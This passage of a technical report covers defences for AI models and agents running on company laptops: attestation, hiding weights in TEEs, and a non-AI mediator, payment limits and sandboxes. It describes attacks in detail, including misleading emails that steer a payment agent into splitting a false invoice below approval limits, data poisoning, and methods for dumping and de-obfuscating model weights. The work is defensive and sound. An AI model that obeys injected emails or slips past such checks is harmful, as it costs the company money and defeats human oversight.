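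The usual remedy is to give the TPM a separate attestation key for each service. The mail provider and the payment service then see unrelated keys and can't use them to combine their records. But the certificate authority that certifies the keys may know that they belong to the same TPM, so the owner has to trust it not to keep or share that information.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes the need for that trust. An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential for a large group of genuine TPMs. With each later quote, the TPM proves that it holds such a credential without revealing which TPM it is, even to the issuer.

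Complete anonymity would weaken the defence against forwarding, because the verifier couldn't tell that a different laptop had answered. As a compromise, DAA lets the TPM compute a pseudonym from its secret and the name of the service. The payment service can then recognise the same laptop at every visit, while the mail provider sees a different pseudonym that it can't match to the first.

Anonymous keys give little privacy if the log identifies the machine. According to the UAPI Group, the measurements in PCR 1 typically include serial and model numbers, and Linux can record a machine identifier in PCR 15. systemd can also record which users have logged in since startup. Messous warns that a detailed combination of claims about a private AI model may likewise identify it, even when the token hides its name.

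In the passport model, the laptop sends its full log only to the company's own verifier, and the payment service receives a short result, for example that an approved agent and model passed the check five minutes ago.

### Identity and behaviour

A correct hash shows which model is running, but not that the model is safe. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to compromise language models of any size. A publisher that overlooked such documents would unknowingly sign a compromised model, and every laptop running it would report the expected hash.

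The TDX and H100 framework of Chantasantitam and colleagues can also attach evidence about a model's behaviour to its hash. It can run an evaluation inside protected hardware and sign a record of the model, the test and the score. The company could require, for instance, a score of at least 95% on a test of spotting fraudulent payment requests. This is better than relying on the publisher's marketing, because the publisher can't invent the score or test a different model. But the score covers only the questions in the test, and an attacker will look for a kind of misleading email that the test left out. A company can also attest the checks that surround a model, but that is part of enforcing rules.

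## Keeping model weights secret from the computer's owner

Proving that a laptop runs the approved model doesn't stop its owner from copying the weights. The publisher in the running example licenses its 8-billion-parameter model to the company, but a copy of the weights would also work on unlicensed machines. Someone who wanted to trick the agent could also use a copy to privately test thousands of misleading emails before sending one.

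Unlike the payment key, the weights cannot stay inside the TPM. Researchers have shown on a development board that a language model can run at a tolerable speed while hidden from the owner. But no AI laptop sold in 2026 seems to offer publishers a documented way to do this on its NPU.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

A publisher can encrypt the weights on the disk, and a thief who takes only the file then gets nothing useful. But the NPU and the CPU can work only with decrypted numbers, so the program that runs the model first has to decrypt the weights into memory. An owner with administrator rights can pause that program and copy its memory. (Cryptographers know ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a language model on a laptop.)

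*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested how well model theft works on phones. Of 46,753 Android apps collected from American and Chinese app stores, 1,468 ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could unpack the app and take them.

To recover the encrypted models, the researchers wrote a tool that a phone's owner could run. It starts an app, waits for the app to use its model, and copies large blocks of memory just before the app releases them. It then searches the copies for words such as "conv1" and "relu", which appear in almost every model file of the most common type. The researchers triggered the model in 29 apps, and the tool recovered a decrypted model from 18 of them. App makers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, so these thefts affected 347 apps.

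Extra layers of encryption didn't help. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The tool still found the decrypted models, because the app had to undo both layers to use them. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors about the leaks. Five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely.

The models stolen in the 2020 study were small, at most about 20 megabytes, and were used for tasks such as recognising faces. The same attack should also work on an 8-gigabyte language model, because a laptop's owner has better debugging tools than a phone's owner and the weights stay in memory for as long as the agent runs.

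*NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a tool called DeMistify automatically extracted models from mobile apps and got 82.73% of them to run. Compiling a model for a particular chip probably won't hide it for long, since *NeuroDeX* also describes a tool that turns compiled models back into readable ones.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for models that run locally. About half of the defence papers deal with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. The more serious defences keep the decrypted weights somewhere the main operating system cannot read, usually a trusted execution environment (TEE).

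### Running a whole language model in a TEE

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete system of this kind built for a small device. The system uses TrustZone, Arm's technology for splitting a processor into two sides. The main operating system and ordinary apps run on one side. The other side, called the trusted execution environment (TEE), has a much smaller operating system that runs a few approved programs. The hardware prevents the ordinary side from reading the TEE's memory.

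TZ-LLM assumes an attacker who controls everything on the ordinary side, including the operating system and the disk. The attacker can try to read the weights directly, make another device in the machine copy them out of memory, or return false results to the TEE's requests to the operating system. This fits the publisher's problem well, because the company that owns the laptop can do all of these things.

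The model file on disk is encrypted, and its key is encrypted under another key that the TEE's hardware protects. Only the inference program inside the TEE can use the model key. Wang and colleagues trust this program, the TEE's operating system, a small NPU driver and the NPU itself.

Phone and laptop makers mostly use TEEs for small jobs, such as checking a fingerprint. A language model needs far more memory and access to the NPU, which is normally controlled by the operating system outside the TEE.

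The researchers' largest model, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, takes about 8 gigabytes of memory. Permanently reserving that much for the TEE would use half of the test board's 16 gigabytes, even when nobody was using the model. The TEE could instead claim the memory only when it needs it, but this is slow. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, each without gaps, so the main operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way.

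In a simple design, starting the model this way added 11.6 seconds:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program, read the model's description and set up the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Clear an unbroken stretch of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from the disk | about 4.2 s (the remainder) |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |

The simple design was even slower after that, because it ran the model on the CPU. Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. For a 512-token prompt, this took 164 seconds.

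**Loading weights in order.** A language model uses its weights layer by layer, in an order that the program knows in advance. TZ-LLM can therefore start computing with the first layer while later layers are still on the disk. Each piece of the model goes through these steps:

1. The main operating system frees the memory right next to the previous piece.
2. It reads the encrypted weights from the disk straight into that memory.
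3. The TEE extends its protected region over the new memory, which locks the operating system out.
4. The TEE checks that nobody has altered the data, and decrypts it.
5. The NPU and CPU compute with the weights while the next pieces load.

The operating system handles the weights only while they are encrypted. It could return the wrong memory address or a corrupted file, but the TEE checks for both.

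Several of these steps compete for the CPU. TZ-LLM prioritizes whichever is needed soonest and can interrupt a long loading step to let a computation run. After the model answers, the TEE keeps as many of the early layers as memory allows, releasing the last layers first. This keeps the protected region contiguous and lets the next answer start immediately with the layers still in memory.

This works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. TZ-LLM loads all of them anyway.

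**Splitting the NPU driver.** Putting a second copy of the NPU's driver in the TEE would be the simplest way to share the NPU, but it would add a lot of code to the TEE. The full driver for the test board's NPU and the parts of Linux it depends on come to an estimated 60,000 lines, and a bug in any of them could expose the weights. Handing the NPU from one full driver to the other also takes 32 milliseconds. At ten tokens a second, even one handover per token would take up almost a third of the time.

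Wang and colleagues therefore left scheduling and power management in the main operating system. They moved only the part that starts a job and notices when it ends into the TEE, which took about 1,000 lines. A protected job runs as follows:

1. The inference program prepares the job in protected memory, and the TEE driver numbers it.
2. The main driver puts an empty "shadow job" in its ordinary queue to hold the place.
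3. When the shadow job's turn comes, the main driver hands the NPU over to the TEE driver.
4. The TEE driver blocks the operating system from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory.
5. The TEE driver checks that the job is the next one in sequence, runs it, and hands the NPU back.

The order within step 4 matters. If the NPU could read protected memory while an earlier job was still running, a malicious operating system could use that job to copy the weights out. The operating system can still refuse to schedule protected jobs, which stops the model from running but doesn't reveal the weights.

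The TZ-LLM tests used four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76.1% to 90.9% compared with the simple protected design.

TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than unprotected models that also load from disk at the start, and it produced later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These slowdowns are small for a system that hides the weights, but the comparison favors TZ-LLM, because an agent that runs all day would normally keep its model in memory. Against an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead on the first token reached 8.5 times with short prompts. With 512-token prompts it was 13.0% to 18.9%, because the computation takes long enough for most of the loading to happen at the same time.

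The company's agent would probably be closer to the second case, because its prompts contain instructions, a tool list and whole emails. If the laptop has spare memory, the TEE can also keep more layers loaded between answers.

**What it leaves out.** Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Someone who chills the memory chips and reads them in another machine can get the weights. That is a serious gap for a publisher, whose adversary owns the laptop and can open it at leisure. (A later section covers attacks on the wires between processor and memory, which threaten even TEEs that do encrypt.)

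They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. TZ-LLM itself adds two such signs, because the operating system can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. These may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. The researchers suggest hiding both with dummy loading and dummy computation.

Another weakness is that everyone has to trust the inference program. It is a modified version of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. The owner can spend months giving it any prompts they like, and a single bug that lets a prompt read memory could leak the weights from inside the TEE.

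### Changing the NPU, the hypervisor or both

TZ-LLM works with existing chips. Other researchers have redesigned the NPU itself, which should give stronger protection but requires a chipmaker to build it.

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) describes protection for NPUs on the same chip as the CPU, including against attackers who physically tamper with memory. Encryption alone doesn't stop such an attacker from replacing data in memory with an older encrypted copy. CPU TEEs detect this by keeping a counter for each block of memory and protecting the counters with a tree of further checks. Each memory access may then need several more, which is a large burden for an NPU that reads gigabytes for every word it generates.

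TNPU omits the tree by relying on the NPU's regular pattern of reading and writing large blocks. It ran 8.75% faster than the usual protection with one NPU and 11% faster with three. These figures compare two protected designs, so they don't show how much slower a protected NPU is than an unprotected one.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) write that commercial TEEs protect NPUs in a coarse and fixed way, which reduces performance by 10% to 20%. Their design, sNPU, lets protected and ordinary programs use different parts of the NPU at the same time, while TZ-LLM makes them take turns. Wang and colleagues point out that sNPU needs new hardware.

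**Virtual machines.** A hypervisor can also prevent the main operating system from accessing the weights by running the model in a separate virtual machine. Researchers have built such a system on a chip closely related to the Rockchip chip used in TZ-LLM. They gave the virtual machine direct access to the NPU, and the model ran almost as fast as without protection. The technique suits older Arm chips and doesn't need contiguous memory.

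Wang and colleagues considered using a hypervisor and rejected it. The hypervisor needs an extra layer of address tables, which slowed ordinary apps in their tests by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%. The slowdown lasts as long as the protection is on, whereas TZ-LLM slows other apps noticeably only while it loads a model. The extra tables also control only what the CPU can read, so the hypervisor has to restrict every other device that can access memory.

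A 2% slowdown would hardly matter on a Windows laptop, since Windows 11 already uses a hypervisor for its security features. A protected virtual machine may well be the easiest way to protect models on PCs, but Microsoft doesn't document one that can use the NPU.

**Decryption on the accelerator.** In another approach, developed for data centres, the publisher encrypts the weights so that only the accelerator can decrypt them. The rest of the computer only passes along encrypted data, so the publisher doesn't have to trust the operating system or even a TEE on the CPU.

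This is harder on a laptop. A data-centre accelerator usually has its own memory, where it can keep the decrypted weights. A laptop's NPU shares main memory with the CPU, so it would need a region of memory that the CPU cannot read, or it would have to decrypt the weights again for every word. It would also need its own private key, and none of the laptop NPUs discussed earlier has a documented one.

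### Splitting and disguising the weights

Many researchers have tried to do without a protected accelerator. In their schemes, the TEE does the lighter computations and sends the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU or NPU. The owner can read everything the accelerator receives, so the TEE disguises the weights before sending them.

Suppose W is a table of weights and X is the input. The TEE gives the accelerator a disguised table W′, and the accelerator returns the product XW′. The TEE then removes the effect of the disguise to get the true product, XW.

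The TEE must be able to remove the disguise with little computation. Adding a random number to every weight, W′ = W + R, would hide the weights very well, but to remove the effect of R, the TEE would have to calculate XR. That is as much work as calculating XW itself, so the TEE would gain nothing from using the accelerator.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes and found that they all rely on four cheap disguises:

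- changing a small fraction of the weights (S)
- adding a simple pattern to the whole table, built from a few columns of random numbers (L)
- multiplying each column by its own number (D)
- shuffling the columns (Π)

Any combination of the four comes down to one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

Zhou and colleagues then broke the full combination. None of the four disguises hides the direction of a column, meaning the proportions between its numbers. For example, suppose a column of the secret model is (3, 4) and the TEE doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it somewhere else in the table. The publisher made its model by fine-tuning a public one, whose matching column is (3.1, 3.9). An attacker can compare directions with the cosine, which is 1 for two columns that point the same way:

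cos((6, 8), (3.1, 3.9)) = 49.8 / 49.82 ≈ 0.9996

For an unrelated column such as (5, −1), the cosine is only about 0.43. The attacker now knows where the column belongs and can compare the two columns' lengths to get a good estimate of the number the TEE multiplied it by. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so accidental matches are much less likely.

The added pattern takes more work to remove. Many schemes change their disguise periodically so that an attacker cannot study one version for long. The attack, called Collapse, exploits these changes. The owner records several disguised versions of the same table and works out which columns correspond. Only the pattern differs between versions, so the owner can calculate it and subtract it. Finally, the owner briefly trains the recovered model on data amounting to no more than 1% of the original training set.

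| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The undisguised weights | 91.1% |
| Weights under all four disguises, after Collapse | 90.0% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Weights under all four disguises, used as they are | 39.7% |

As the last row shows, someone who simply runs or retrains the disguised model gets a worse result than they would from the public model. This helps explain why such schemes look safe when their inventors test them.

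The tests covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The attack's algebra does not depend on the model's size, but the results could differ for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes text. The attack also needs a public model closely related to the secret one. Many companies start from a public model, but a publisher that trained its model from scratch and never released a version of it would be harder to attack this way.

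Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and several rows together. The copies made with Collapse against this disguise were on average no better than those made from the public model alone. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they say they do not claim it is secure in general. Earlier schemes also resisted the attacks their inventors tried, so a publisher should be wary of trusting a valuable model to this one.

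Disguises can also slow a model down. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of a small language model took 923 milliseconds under the strongest published scheme, and the GPU was working for only about 6 of those. Nearly all the rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and removing the disguise. The prototype was written in Python and not built for speed, but every layer of every model would need the same exchanges.

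Another approach is to train the model so that everything valuable ends up in a small part kept in the TEE, while the rest reveals nothing important. Wang and colleagues object that this requires the publisher to change how it builds the model and still leaves some of the weights exposed.

### What computers sold in 2026 offer

A publisher that wants to use a TEE on customers' laptops has few options. The two main kinds of TEE are application TEEs, which shield part of one program, and virtual-machine TEEs, which shield a whole virtual machine.

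Intel included SGX, its application TEE, in consumer Core processors for several years, then dropped it starting with the 11th generation. PCs needed SGX to play 4K Blu-ray films, so people who bought newer machines could no longer play their discs on them. If a model publisher ties its licence to one chip feature, its customers may likewise be unable to run the model on newer computers.

Today Intel offers SGX and its virtual-machine TEE, TDX, on Xeon processors for servers. AMD's equivalent for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, is a feature of its EPYC server processors. The chips in AI laptops look like this:

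| Processor | Hardware TEE for an outside publisher's code | Documented protection for the path to the NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra | None | None |
| AMD Ryzen AI | None | None |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X | TrustZone, but normally only for code that the chipmaker or laptop maker approves | None |
| Apple M series | None | Only for Apple's own tasks, in the Neural Engine's secure mode |

Snapdragon laptops are the closest match for TZ-LLM. Wang and colleagues examined an open-source Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could split it in the same way. To use TZ-LLM on these laptops, a publisher would need Qualcomm or the laptop maker to sign the inference program, change the NPU driver and set aside memory for the TEE. Arm has also designed a virtual-machine TEE for its newer processors, but Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices don't have it yet.

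Some business laptops encrypt all of their memory, but the owner's operating system can still read the weights. This encryption is therefore not a TEE, though a buyer could mistake it for one.

VBS enclaves in Windows are the most widely available alternative. Before releasing the key to an enclave, the publisher's server could use the TPM to check that the hypervisor started normally. This would stop an owner who has only software tools, unless they found a flaw in the isolation.

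However, the enclave runs on the CPU, and Microsoft documents no way for it to pass weights to the NPU without exposing them to the main system. The publisher would therefore have to run the model on the CPU, which would be much slower. On the Rockchip board, for example, the NPU processed prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model 12.5 times as fast as the CPU, but generated tokens only 1.3 times as fast. Laptop CPUs are much faster than that board's, so a small model in an enclave might still be usable for short prompts.

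A workstation could protect the weights all the way to the GPU if its server processor and NVIDIA card both support it. That is realistic for a research group that shares one machine, but not for a company with 500 laptops.

### Licensing weights to one device

Publishers also want to stop customers from using one licence on many machines. Sun and colleagues examined phone apps and found 60 cases in which different companies used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of this sharing may have been legal, but companies have a clear financial motive to share licences, since one supplier of face-recognition models charged 50,000 to 200,000 dollars a year for a licence that works offline.

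Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose to tie each licence to a particular computer:

1. The computer's security hardware produces an attestation report.
2. The publisher's licence server checks the report against the hardware maker's certificates.
3. The server encrypts the key for the weights so that only this computer's security hardware can decrypt it.
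4. The computer decrypts the key and loads the weights into the inference program, without saving a decrypted copy to the disk.

If an employee copies the encrypted model and the licence to a computer at home, that computer cannot decrypt the key. A laptop with a TPM could provide this useful protection today.

The weak point is step 4. The scheme binds the key to the computer, but the decrypted weights go into an ordinary inference program in ordinary memory. An owner can copy them from there, much as Sun and colleagues did on phones, and the copy works without a licence. Keeping the weights off the disk doesn't prevent this.

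Vinjam and Narukulla also list the TPM, TrustZone, SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave as if they were interchangeable. A TPM can decrypt the key but can't run the model, so it has to release the key to software. The Secure Enclave can't run the model either, because it doesn't run outside developers' code. TrustZone and SGX can keep both the key and the weights inside, but only if the whole inference program runs there too. Two vendors could therefore advertise "hardware-bound licensing" when one's product stops only casual copying and the other's resists an owner with full control of the operating system.

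The proposal includes no working system and no analysis of who might attack the licence. Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the architecture and believes that tying weights to a device in this way is new, but Birkholz and colleagues described a very similar use of attestation in 2023, in which a manufacturer releases a model only to a device that has proved its state.

Even in a modest licence scheme, the publisher should have a quick way to renew licences before it issues the first one. If a laptop breaks, the publisher has to issue a new licence for its replacement, and it can't be sure that the old laptop is gone. If the key can be unlocked only when the PCRs hold certain values, a firmware update can lock the customer out of a model it has paid for.

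Expiry dates are also hard to enforce on a machine whose owner can change the clock. A TPM has its own clock, which the owner cannot turn back without erasing the TPM's keys, and it can be set to stop releasing a key after a certain time. This clock stops while the laptop is off, so a licence for 1,000 hours of use would be easier to enforce than one that ends on 31 December. Once the key has been released, though, an owner who has copied the weights can keep using them after either kind of licence expires.

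For the company in the running example, a contract might protect the publisher better than these technical measures. An established, identifiable business has a lot to lose if somebody finds an unlicensed copy. The publisher could also give each customer slightly different weights, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from. Neither approach would do much to protect a model that the publisher sells to millions of anonymous buyers.

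### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a future laptop kept the weights perfectly secret, its owner could still ask the model questions, record the answers and train another model to imitate it. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe this as the step an attacker takes after the others have failed. In their example, the developer of a phone app that diagnoses illnesses encrypts the model, runs it in a TEE and hides the patterns in its memory traffic. The attacker then sends the model carefully chosen inputs and collects its responses.

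A local model makes such copying easier in some ways. A cloud provider can charge for each question, limit how many a customer asks and look for suspicious patterns. On a laptop, questions cost only electricity, and the publisher doesn't see them. At ten words a second, one laptop running nonstop produces about 26 million words a month, and 20 laptops would produce about half a billion.

The imitation will usually be worse than the original, especially on subjects that the questions didn't cover. Training it also takes work, whereas stolen weights are an exact copy, ready to use. But the owner may want only one skill, such as processing invoices, and a smaller model may be able to learn that from a moderate number of examples.

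Nayan and colleagues review defences that include detecting unusual series of questions and giving slightly misleading answers to them. On a laptop, both would have to run inside the TEE with the model, or the owner could remove them. Misleading answers are also risky in an agent that orders payments, because an honest customer with an unusual question would get them too. A daily limit on answers would be safer, but a busy agent may legitimately need as many answers as someone copying the model.

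## Enforcing rules on a local model or agent

Even if a company knows exactly which model its laptop is running, the agent built on that model can still pay a false invoice. To prevent this, the company needs something that checks the agent's actions against company rules, such as one requiring a person to approve any payment above 200 euros.

The company could write that rule into the system prompt. But then only the model applies it, and a misleading email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the rule. The check has to happen somewhere the email has no influence. The possible places differ in what information they have and in how someone could get around them:

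| Where the rule is | What it can check | How someone gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anything the company can put into words | A misleading email |
| NPU | Which compiled program the NPU runs | Running the model on the CPU or GPU |
| Operating system sandbox | Files, network addresses and access to the screen | A flaw in the sandbox, or a harmful request to a permitted address |
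| Mediator, a separate non-AI program that checks each request | The action, amount and recipient | Taking over the mediator or the operating system |
| Payment service | Every order that arrives | Staying within the service's limits |

### Why the NPU is a poor place for rules

When the agent prepares a payment, the inference program turns the prompt into numbers and gives the NPU tables of them to multiply. The multiplications are the same whatever the text is about. The NPU's output leads to a score for every possible next token. Software on the CPU usually picks a token, turns it into text and starts the next round. A payment order might take 40 rounds. The agent's software recognizes "250 euros" as an amount only when it reads the finished text.

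The payment rule is easier to write, inspect and update in an ordinary program than in the NPU's firmware. If a chipmaker built the rule into the firmware, the firmware would need the model's tokenizer, the format in which this agent writes payment orders, and a record of what the agent has spent today.

The model can also run on another chip. Windows ML falls back to the GPU or CPU when the NPU fails. According to NVIDIA's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026), Windows now sends requests for Phi Silica, Microsoft's small language model, to the GPU on PCs with NVIDIA's RTX graphics cards. A rule enforced only in the NPU would stop applying if the employee got one of these cards.

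The NPU is a reasonable place to enforce a rule about which programs it may run. Apple's kernel driver, for example, checks a program's signature before the program reaches the Neural Engine. But such a rule doesn't prevent an approved model from producing a bad payment order.

### NPUs as security sensors

Some companies sell the NPU as security hardware in a different sense, as a chip that runs security software's AI models. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in March that it was adapting Falcon, its software for protecting company computers, to Intel's AI chips. In *On-device AI security moves below the OS in AI PCs*, Villamil (2026) quotes an Intel director who described CrowdStrike's first AI model to run on an Intel NPU, in a Dell computer. The article comes from a paid media partner of CrowdStrike's conference. According to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the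 AI Revolution*, version 8.10 of the company's sensor is shipping with a small language model that runs on the NPU.

Suppose an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot. A model on the NPU estimates whether the text is sensitive, and Falcon uses the result to block or allow the paste under the company's policy. The NPU is efficient enough to run this check all day, and the text doesn't have to leave the laptop for classification. But Falcon does the blocking, so if malware with administrator rights managed to switch it off, the NPU wouldn't stop the paste.

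The classifier can also be wrong. If a company's employees paste 10,000 harmless texts a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, Falcon interrupts someone 100 times a day. The company will probably loosen the policy after a week of these false alarms.

Dell adds signals from below the operating system, such as alerts about tampered firmware, to the console that security analysts already use. These signals help detect an attack, but an analyst or another program still has to act on them. A buyer can tell most of these products apart by asking the vendor what happens to a forbidden action if the security software isn't running.

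### A mediator outside the model

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, gives the clearest description of the alternative. It assumes that attackers will manage to mislead the model. Microsoft writes, "Model output should recommend actions, not authorize them." A mediator, which must not be another AI model, decides whether to authorize each action. It has a list of permitted actions, restricts their details, limits how often the agent can take them, and releases credentials only for actions it has approved.

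A payment would go through these steps:

1. The model writes a payment order, and the agent passes it to the mediator as an action, an amount and a recipient.
2. The mediator compares the order with its rules, ignoring any explanation the model has added.
3. If the rules require a person, the mediator shows the employee the amount and recipient and waits for a fingerprint.
4. The mediator has the TPM sign the order, and sends it to the payment service itself.
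5. It records the order and the rule that allowed it.

The agent never holds the payment key. If the mediator gave the agent a general access token in step 4, the agent could reuse the token for an order the mediator hadn't checked. Microsoft therefore recommends tying a credential to the approved action as well as to the approved software.

The mediator also needs its own user account, because an agent in the same account could request a signature directly from the TPM.

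*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) gives Microsoft's reason for moving control out of the model in one of its own cloud agents. Having a person review everything is safer than giving the agent permanent credentials, but it leaves the agent with little autonomy. A mediator lets routine actions through, so the employee only has to review the rest.

The conditions for a person to review an agent's action should be set in code, not left to the model. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* calls it a critical mistake to let the model decide which actions are routine, because an email that misleads the model about a payment can also persuade it that nobody needs to review the payment. The guidance also recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user's, so that the company can later tell whether the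 employee or the agent ordered a payment.

### A payment limit, worked through

Suppose the company gives its mediator three rules. The recipient must be on a supplier list that only the accounts department can change. Any payment above 200 euros needs the employee's fingerprint. Payments without a fingerprint may total at most 1,000 euros a day.

One morning the agent sends the following requests, some of them because of misleading emails:

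| Request | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| 180 euros to supplier A | Pays |
| 250 euros to supplier B | Pays after the employee's fingerprint |
| 190 euros to a new account named in an email | Refuses |
| Eight payments of 190 euros to supplier C | Pays four and refuses four |

The last row shows a gap in the rules. Supplier C has sent a false invoice for 1,520 euros, with a note asking for payment in eight parts. Each part is below 200 euros, so none needs a fingerprint. The first four cost the company 760 euros without anyone's approval and bring the day's total to 940 euros. The mediator blocks the fifth because it would take the total past 1,000.

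The company can close this loophole by applying the 200-euro limit to each supplier's daily total. The second payment to supplier C would then bring that total to 380 euros, and the mediator would require a fingerprint. A dishonest supplier could still get 200 euros a day, or 4,400 euros over 22 working days, if nobody checked the accounts. If the attacker could mislead the agent about every supplier on the list, up to 22,000 euros a month could be paid without a fingerprint.

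The mediator's main benefit is that the company can calculate the largest loss from unapproved payments and choose limits it can afford, even though it can't predict what a misled model will do.

The misled agent could also pay a genuine invoice twice, or pay one that the company is disputing, without breaking the rules. It could leak a password or other information in the message to the recipient, which can be up to 140 characters long in a European bank transfer. The mediator can prevent that leak by writing the message itself from the invoice number. None of these rules stops a much older fraud, in which someone persuades the accounts department to change a supplier's bank details.

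Payments are easy to check because an amount is a number. The agent in the running example can also send mail. A mediator can check the recipient but can't easily tell whether an attachment should leave the company. Microsoft accepts that mediation doesn't make every permitted action safe, and asks for independent approval or a fail-safe for actions with serious or irreversible consequences.

The payment service should also enforce the daily limit. Malware that controls the laptop's kernel could rewrite the mediator's rules or feed it false totals, but the payment service keeps its own total on its own machines. The service has no record of which invoices are genuine, so the company still needs the mediator to enforce the finer rules.

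### Credentials on a lease

A laptop that was secure when it received its credentials may not stay secure. Microsoft's guidance therefore limits how long a laptop can use a credential before it has to renew it with fresh evidence of its state.

In the running example, the laptop could send the verifier a TPM quote at 9:00. If the evidence matches the approved state, the login server gives the mediator an access token that lasts ten minutes and works only with the laptop's hardware-bound key. Before 9:10, the verifier sends a new nonce and the laptop has to produce a new quote. If the IT department has since withdrawn its approval of this version of the agent, the laptop gets no new token. 500 laptops would require 3,000 checks an hour, less than one a second.

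A fresh quote won't reveal malware that took over a program after startup, so the company would want to base the lease on other evidence as well, such as repeated hashing of the model.

Leases also work much better for access tokens than for keys to model weights. The payment service can refuse an expired token, but an owner who has copied the weights still has them after the lease ends.

### Machines that are offline

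A disconnected laptop can't renew a lease or check whether someone has revoked it. Microsoft writes that such machines have to verify evidence and enforce rules locally, and should postpone risky operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence.

The mediator can easily postpone a payment until the laptop reconnects and renews its lease, because the order can't reach the payment service while the laptop is offline. Local actions are harder to handle, because the agent needs no connection to delete files or read customer data already on the disk.

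The company has to choose how long the laptop may keep doing these things on its own. A one-hour lease cuts off the agent partway through an employee's long train journey, while a 24-hour lease may give a thief who can get past the login up to a day with it. If the mediator relies on the TPM's clock, the lease can also last longer than intended, because that clock stops when the laptop is off.

Different actions should probably have different leases. Reading the employee's own calendar could work offline for a week, while bulk access to customer records could require a connection every time. For actions in between, the mediator can allow a fixed number, for example 20 file deletions, before the laptop has to reconnect. It should keep that count in one of the TPM's counters, which only go up. If the count were in a file, someone could restore an earlier copy and get another 20 deletions.

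### Sandboxes for agents on Windows and macOS

A mediator works only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that can run code could write its own program to contact the payment service, or search the disk for a forgotten API key. A sandbox blocks these routes by restricting which files and network addresses a program can reach.

On Windows, the main system for enforcing rules on a local agent is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists what the agent may use, and Windows enforces it. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration because that seems quicker, the container should block the change. The agent can't edit the policy, so it can't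 give itself more access.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several strengths of isolation:

| Type | How it separates the agent | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Restricts files and network addresses, within the employee's own environment | Coding agents that need quick responses |
| Session isolation | Runs the agent under its own account, with a separate desktop and clipboard | Long tasks alongside the employee's work |
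| Micro-VM | Uses the hypervisor to run the agent in a small virtual machine | Untrusted code or sensitive data |

Session isolation runs the agent in a separate account, which keeps it away from keys that belong to the employee's account. It also gives the agent a separate desktop, so an agent that controls the mouse cannot click "approve" on its own payment.

Process isolation would have limited the attack that Loupia described, in which a text file led a coding agent to install a malicious package. The package would have run in the agent's container, where it could still have damaged the project. It could not have read the browser's cookies, provided the policy blocked access to the browser's folder.

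MXC is new and has changed quickly. When Microsoft published the preview code in June 2026, it warned that some of the generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The Windows version couldn't yet filter network traffic by host. Version 1.0 came out on October 7. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), micro-VMs were still experimental at that point, and MXC has an audit mode that turns off the sandbox's protection. If an administrator left that mode on after testing, the policy would look correct but provide no protection.

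The company's choice of agent matters too, because not every agent supported MXC in October. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among those that did, with Anthropic's Claude Code to follow. Microsoft had also promised a way for IT departments to manage the containers through Intune, its tool for administering company devices, but until that is released, developers control more of the sandbox than employers do.

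macOS has had a sandbox called Seatbelt for many years. A profile lists what a program may do, and the kernel applies it to the program and anything it starts. MXC uses Seatbelt on Macs, so a developer can write one policy for both systems, although the June preview still called its Mac support experimental. The features also differed, and a developer should test each rule on each system.

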